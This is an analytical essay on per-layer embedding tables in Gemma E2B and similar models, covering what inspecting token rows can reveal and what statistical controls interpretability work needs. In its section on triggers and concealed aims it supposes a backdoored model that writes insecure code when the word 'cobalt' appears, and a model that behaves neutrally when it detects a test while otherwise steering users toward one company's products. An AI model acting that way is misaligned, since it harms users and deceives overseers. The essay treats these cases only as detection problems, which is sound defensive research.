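*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Meituan's LongCat team, directly compares phrase tables with token tables. The team started from mixture-of-experts models that use 790 million parameters per token and trained on 300 billion tokens. One version adds n-gram embeddings to the input embedding before the first layer. Another, which they call PLE, has a token table in every layer. The models in each comparison have the same total number of parameters.

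Their "PLE" is not Gemma's mechanism. It replaces the up-projection in the feed-forward block, as STEM does, whereas Gemma leaves that block intact.

The n-gram version had a lower loss than the version with token tables. Liu and colleagues plot the losses without listing values and attribute the difference to n-gram embeddings being easier to learn from. But the two versions differ in what they look up, where the result enters, and whether the up-projection remains.

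They then combined the ideas by giving every layer its own n-gram table. This was only slightly better than n-gram embeddings at the input, and the advantage mostly disappeared in wider or deeper models. The combination also needs a large extra matrix in each layer, so they left it out of their larger model.

The deeper models indirectly test the second account. N-gram embeddings at the input helped less in LongCat models with more than 20 double-sized layers. The team attributes this to the embedding's shrinking share of the residual stream. If that were the main problem, adding the embedding again at every layer should have solved it, but doing so gave no consistent gain. The test isn't decisive, because removing the up-projection may have cancelled some of the benefit.

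The larger model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, has 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in n-gram embeddings. Compared with a version that had more experts instead of these embeddings, it scored 5.1 points higher on BBH, which tests reasoning, but 0.8 lower on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. Engram also improved reasoning more than general knowledge.

Both teams also looked for the best size for a lookup table. They held the total number of parameters fixed, so a larger table left fewer parameters for the experts. Liu and colleagues recommend giving n-gram embeddings at most half of all parameters, while Engram worked best when its table held 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. E2B's table looks large by these standards, at 50.8% of the text parameters, but on a phone that keeps the table in slower storage, a large table can be worthwhile even if each row adds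 little.

### What carries over to Gemma

Nobody appears to have tested any of the three accounts on Gemma's own table, so the table's role has to be inferred from its structure and from these other models.

The second account explains Gemma's projection component better than it explains the table. The projection already brings the main embedding back to every layer, and its 256 numbers are enough to tell tokens apart. Using the much larger table for the same purpose would be wasteful. The table could still help distinguish pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", whose main embeddings, and therefore projection components, may be too similar. EmbeddingGemma 2's results without a table are consistent with the projection being enough to identify tokens, at least in a search model.

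The Bank of Values result can't explain Gemma's late rows either. Those tables improve what late layers collect from other positions, whereas E2B's late updates affect only their own positions. These updates might give the last few layers a precise record of the current token to use in predicting the next one.

The third account is plausible for the early rows, but the effect is probably smaller than in Engram, because much of Engram's benefit seems to come from recognising phrases. The first account has a similar limit. A row can hold facts about "Madrid" if that is a single token, but "Alexander the Great" has no row of its own, so facts about him would have to be spread over the rows of several common words or stored elsewhere.

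Mean-ablating E2B's table rows while leaving the projection component in place could distinguish between these accounts. If the table mainly stores facts, performance should drop much more on questions that rely on memory than on questions about a passage. If it mainly restores the token's identity, performance should drop only slightly, because the projection still identifies the token. If it mainly reduces the computation needed in early layers, replacing the rows at layers 0 to 13 should lower performance on both kinds of question.

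Both sets of questions should require short written answers, so that guessing doesn't raise the score on one of them. To compare early layers with late ones, the researcher should change only the last token's rows, because only those can affect the answer at every layer.

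## What inspection can and cannot show

Most of a language model's weights help to process every token, so it is hard to say what any one of them is for. The per-layer table looks easier to understand because every row has a label: one token at one layer. Some designers count this as an advantage in itself. Sadhukhan and colleagues, for example, credit STEM's rows with "clear, token-level semantics". The argument that such a table makes a model easier to interpret has four premises:

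1. Each row belongs to one token.
2. A token has a stable meaning.
3. Reading a row is enough to tell what it does.
4. The rows carry what matters for the model's behaviour.

### One row for each token

Gemma's per-layer embeddings for text are labelled by token by design. An ordinary feed-forward block has no such labels, so researchers have to run a lot of text through the model to learn what each part responds to. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) presents a model designed to avoid this problem. Its feed-forward blocks receive the token's main embedding instead of the hidden state, so they have only as many possible inputs as the vocabulary has tokens. Researchers can therefore compute every output in advance and look it up by token.

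A row's token label can be misleading because a token is often only a fragment of a word, and the fragment's row is used for every word that contains it. The label is also misleading for row 0, which belongs to the padding token but is used for every image and audio position.

### Stable meanings

Some tokens, such as "ibuprofen" if it is a single token, mean nearly the same thing in every context. There is also some evidence that token-indexed parts of a model group words sensibly. In MemoryLLM, Jaiswal and colleagues clustered all the tokens by how strongly they activated each part of the first feed-forward block, and found groups of punctuation marks, personal names and places.

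These clusters could come from the token embeddings rather than from anything the block has learned. The block receives each token's embedding directly, and multiplying vectors by even a random matrix roughly preserves which ones are close together. Repeating the analysis with random weights in the block would show how much its training contributes to the clusters. Gemma's projection component needs the same control.

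Other tokens have several meanings. *MoME* (2026) objects that a lookup by token number retrieves the same vector for "python" whether it means the programming language or the animal. Its design stores several vectors and uses the hidden state to choose among them. The objection is weaker for Gemma, because a row could hold programming information in some coordinates and animal information in others. The gate could then select between them, but someone reading the row would see only the mixture.

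### From a row to its effect

Within a single layer, the case for inferring a row's effect from its values is fairly good, because each coordinate writes in a fixed direction and the gate can reverse its sign only weakly. *Memory Attention* describes a similar arrangement, in which token-specific vectors supply the information and a gate computed from the hidden state adjusts how much each vector contributes.

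Still, in the earlier "bank" example, one per-layer vector produced two almost perpendicular updates, and later layers can transform whatever an update adds. A row therefore narrows down the possible effects but doesn't determine which one occurs. There is a guarantee only when a coordinate of the per-layer vector is exactly zero, in which case that layer's update cannot use the coordinate's write direction in any context.

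### How much depends on the rows

MemoryLLM also provides the best evidence that token-indexed parts can matter. Jaiswal and colleagues halved the output of every feed-forward block in a trained 1B model and concluded that recall declined more than reasoning. The table shows the results of five of their eight tests, with the score expected from guessing.

| Test | Their category | Full strength | Half strength | Guessing |
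|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Recall | 36.1% | 10.9% | About 0% |
| ARC-Easy | Recall | 51.6% | 31.7% | About 25% |
| HellaSwag | Reasoning | 37.2% | 33.0% | 25% |
| PIQA | Reasoning | 70.2% | 68.0% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | Reasoning | 52.3% | 50.1% | 50% |

WinoGrande can't support the conclusion, because the model was barely above guessing to begin with. LAMBADA is an odd test of recall, since it asks for the last word of a passage, which people need the whole passage to guess. The other three fit the claim. The model lost about 75% of its margin over guessing on ARC-Easy, 35% on HellaSwag and 11% on PIQA.

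Gemma's rows probably matter less, since Gemma keeps its ordinary feed-forward blocks. MemoryLLM cuts its feed-forward blocks off from context, which makes it easier to inspect but worse at predicting text. With 737 million parameters in total, it had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. Relying more on parts that ignore context may make a model easier to inspect but less capable for a given number of parameters.

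### A split name and a changed row

Suppose the tokeniser splits "Guwahati", a city in Assam, into "Gu", "wah" and "ati". The name, like "Alexander the Great", then has no row of its own. By the last fragment, the hidden state may identify the city and the gate can respond to that, but the model looks up the same row for "ati" as it does in any other word containing that fragment.

In some languages, words are often split into several tokens. *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026), which adapts Gemma 4 E2B to Assamese, reports that the original tokeniser causes "extreme subword fragmentation" in the language's script. Per-layer tables are therefore likely to be much less informative about Assamese words than English ones. Anyone comparing languages should first count how many of the chosen words are single tokens in each language.

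Training adjusts a row only when its token occurs. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate in their work on TIDE that, in a run of 200 billion tokens, this would happen about 1,660 times for the rarest tokens and 1.66 billion times for the most common. A sharp change in a row during fine-tuning is therefore good evidence that its token appeared in the fine-tuning data, but poor evidence of what the model learned about that token.

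For example, a company might fine-tune E2B on customer service conversations. The row for "refund" could change a lot just because the word appears in most of them. The model could also learn a new refund policy without any change to the row, since many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and usually leaves the embedding tables unchanged. A researcher can test whether a changed row matters by restoring the old row in the tuned model and checking whether the model's answers about refunds change.

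### Two contexts, one row

The word "safe" has the same 35 rows in "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe", so those rows can't show whether the sentence calls the drug safe. More generally, the rows can't show anything that depends on the surrounding words, because they are the same wherever the word appears.

Let $T_t$ be all the rows of token $t$, and let $F$ be any procedure that turns them into an answer, such as a clustering method, a trained classifier or a person looking at a plot. If $t$ occurs in two contexts, $F$ receives $T_t$ both times and gives the same answer, $F(T_t)$. If the correct answers differ, $F$ must be wrong at least once, and more training data or a larger classifier can't help. For text, the proof also covers the full per-layer vectors, because they too depend only on the token.

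The same reasoning puts a ceiling on accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_t P(t)\,\max_y P(y \mid t)$$

Here $P(t)$ is the share of examples that involve token $t$, and $P(y \mid t)$ is how often $y$ is the correct answer for that token. If "python" means the language in 70% of a test set and the animal in 30%, no classifier given only that token's rows can score above 70%. A higher score would mean context had leaked into the classifier's input.

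Reading the rows of every word in the sentence can avoid this limit, since "not" has its own rows. But if every token has a distinct row, the ordered rows contain the whole text. A powerful enough classifier could infer from them anything the text reveals, which would show what the classifier can do rather than what Gemma does. Averaging the rows discards word order, so it doesn't solve the problem either. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same average if their tokens match.

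The gate can respond to "not" before "safe", but not to a negation that comes later. In "The claim that the drug is safe is false", the hidden state and gate at "safe" are the same as they would be if the sentence ended in "true". A researcher would have to look for the difference at the last word or after it.

Because per-layer vectors for text ignore context, E2B has exactly 262,144 × 35 = 9,175,040 possible ones, and a laptop can compute and check them all. A researcher can therefore prove a statement such as "no token in any text has a value above 5 on coordinate 7 at layer 20". Hidden states can't be checked this way in practice, because there are about $10^{54}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Such proofs don't cover the updates, which depend on the gate, or image and audio positions.

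### Facts, biases, triggers and concealed aims

People usually inspect a model to learn about its behaviour. The table below shows what each kind of inspection could contribute to answering four common questions.

| Question | Reading the table | Recording the gates | Changing rows and rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know a fact? | At most a hint | No | Shows whether a row helps produce the answer |
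| Does it have a bias about a word? | Can show stored associations | Can show which coordinates a text uses | Can show whether the row affects the output |
| Does it react to a planted trigger word? | Yes, if someone altered the row | Useful once there is a suspect | Can confirm the row's role |
| Does it pursue a concealed aim? | No | At most shows that two situations differ | No |

The most direct evidence that E2B has learned the capital of Spain is that it answers correctly when the question is asked in several forms. Even if a classifier could predict capitals from country rows, that wouldn't show that the model uses the same information. Swapping rows can show that the rows affect the answer, but not that they store the fact.

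**Biases.** The table is more useful here, because a bias about a word may be present in many contexts. A researcher could check whether the rows for some first names are closer to words for crime than the rows for other names of similar frequency. They would also need to run the same test on the main embedding table, because the per-layer rows might only repeat an association already there, like the one between "afraid" and "scared" in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. They could test for an effect on behaviour by swapping the rows of two names in otherwise identical job applications and comparing the model's ratings.

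Suppose someone has trained a copy of E2B to write insecure code whenever the prompt contains the trigger word "cobalt". If the training changed that token's rows in the per-layer table, subtracting the original table will reveal the change, although ordinary fine-tuning may have changed many other rows too. The *modeling gemma4* code ties the output layer to the main embedding table, not the per-layer table, so an altered per-layer row has no effect unless its token is in the text. This makes a suspicious row fairly easy to test.

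A clean table doesn't prove there is no trigger. The attacker may have changed only the attention or feed-forward weights, or used a phrase made of common words. A researcher could instead add each of the 262,144 tokens in turn to a coding request and check the output, which is practical for a small model. Testing every pair of tokens would take about 69 billion runs.

**Concealed aims.** A model might give neutral advice when a prompt looks like a test but otherwise steer users towards one company's products. The row for "recommend" is the same in both situations, so the table can't reveal the difference. The gates might differ, but they also differ between any two prompts with different wording. Even if a gate pattern reliably separated tests from ordinary use, it would show only that the model distinguishes them, not what it is trying to achieve. Comparing the model's advice in the two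 situations would provide much better evidence.

### What turns a picture into a finding

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

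*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models has similar problems. In one demonstration, 300 sentences from film reviews went through a version of BERT with random weights. Several directions in its hidden states correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier predicted this with some success. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a classifier can learn that "terrible" usually appears in bad reviews.

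Both problems could easily occur with Gemma's table. E2B has 8,960 coordinates across its layers, so testing each at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 448 false positives if none of them were related to the property under study.

A linear classifier might perfectly separate 100 pleasant words from 100 unpleasant ones by their rows at layer 12, but the same would happen with random rows. In 256 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate up to 257 points however they are labelled, apart from rare special arrangements.

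A better test uses held-out words. If the researcher trains the classifier on 100 of the words and tests it on the other 100, a random table should score about 50%. A score of 85% with the real table would suggest that the language model's training had stored something related to pleasantness there. Repeating the test with only token frequency, and then with the main embeddings, would help show whether the per-layer rows add anything.

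To test whether the model uses this information, the researcher could shift rows along the classifier's direction and check whether the model's continuations become more positive, then compare the effect with shifts of the same size in random directions. Twenty random directions are just enough for a 5% test, because the classifier's direction would produce the largest increase of the 21 by chance only 4.8% of the time.

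A failed causal test would be less informative, because several parts of a network can each produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons* emphasises this problem, known as overdetermination. In Gemma, for instance, the main embedding can make up for a changed row. A successful test has limits too. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, distinguishes finding the component responsible for a behaviour from changing the behaviour, and criticises researchers for often blurring the two.

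*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), which predates *The Dead Salmons*, objects to dismissals of the field and points to its growing number of successes. *The Dead Salmons* answers several rival views, including the view that better methods will fix the failures. It replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls. It also accepts that exploratory work doesn't need the full procedure, which seems right for most plots of Gemma's table, since a map of rows is a good way to find something to test.

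Another rival view is that an explanation only has to be useful. This is reasonable for tasks like trigger detection, where a method could work well even if nobody fully understood why. But researchers still need to measure the method's usefulness against a control. For example, they could plant triggers in 50 copies of E2B, fine-tune another 50 on harmless text, and count how many in each group the method flags.
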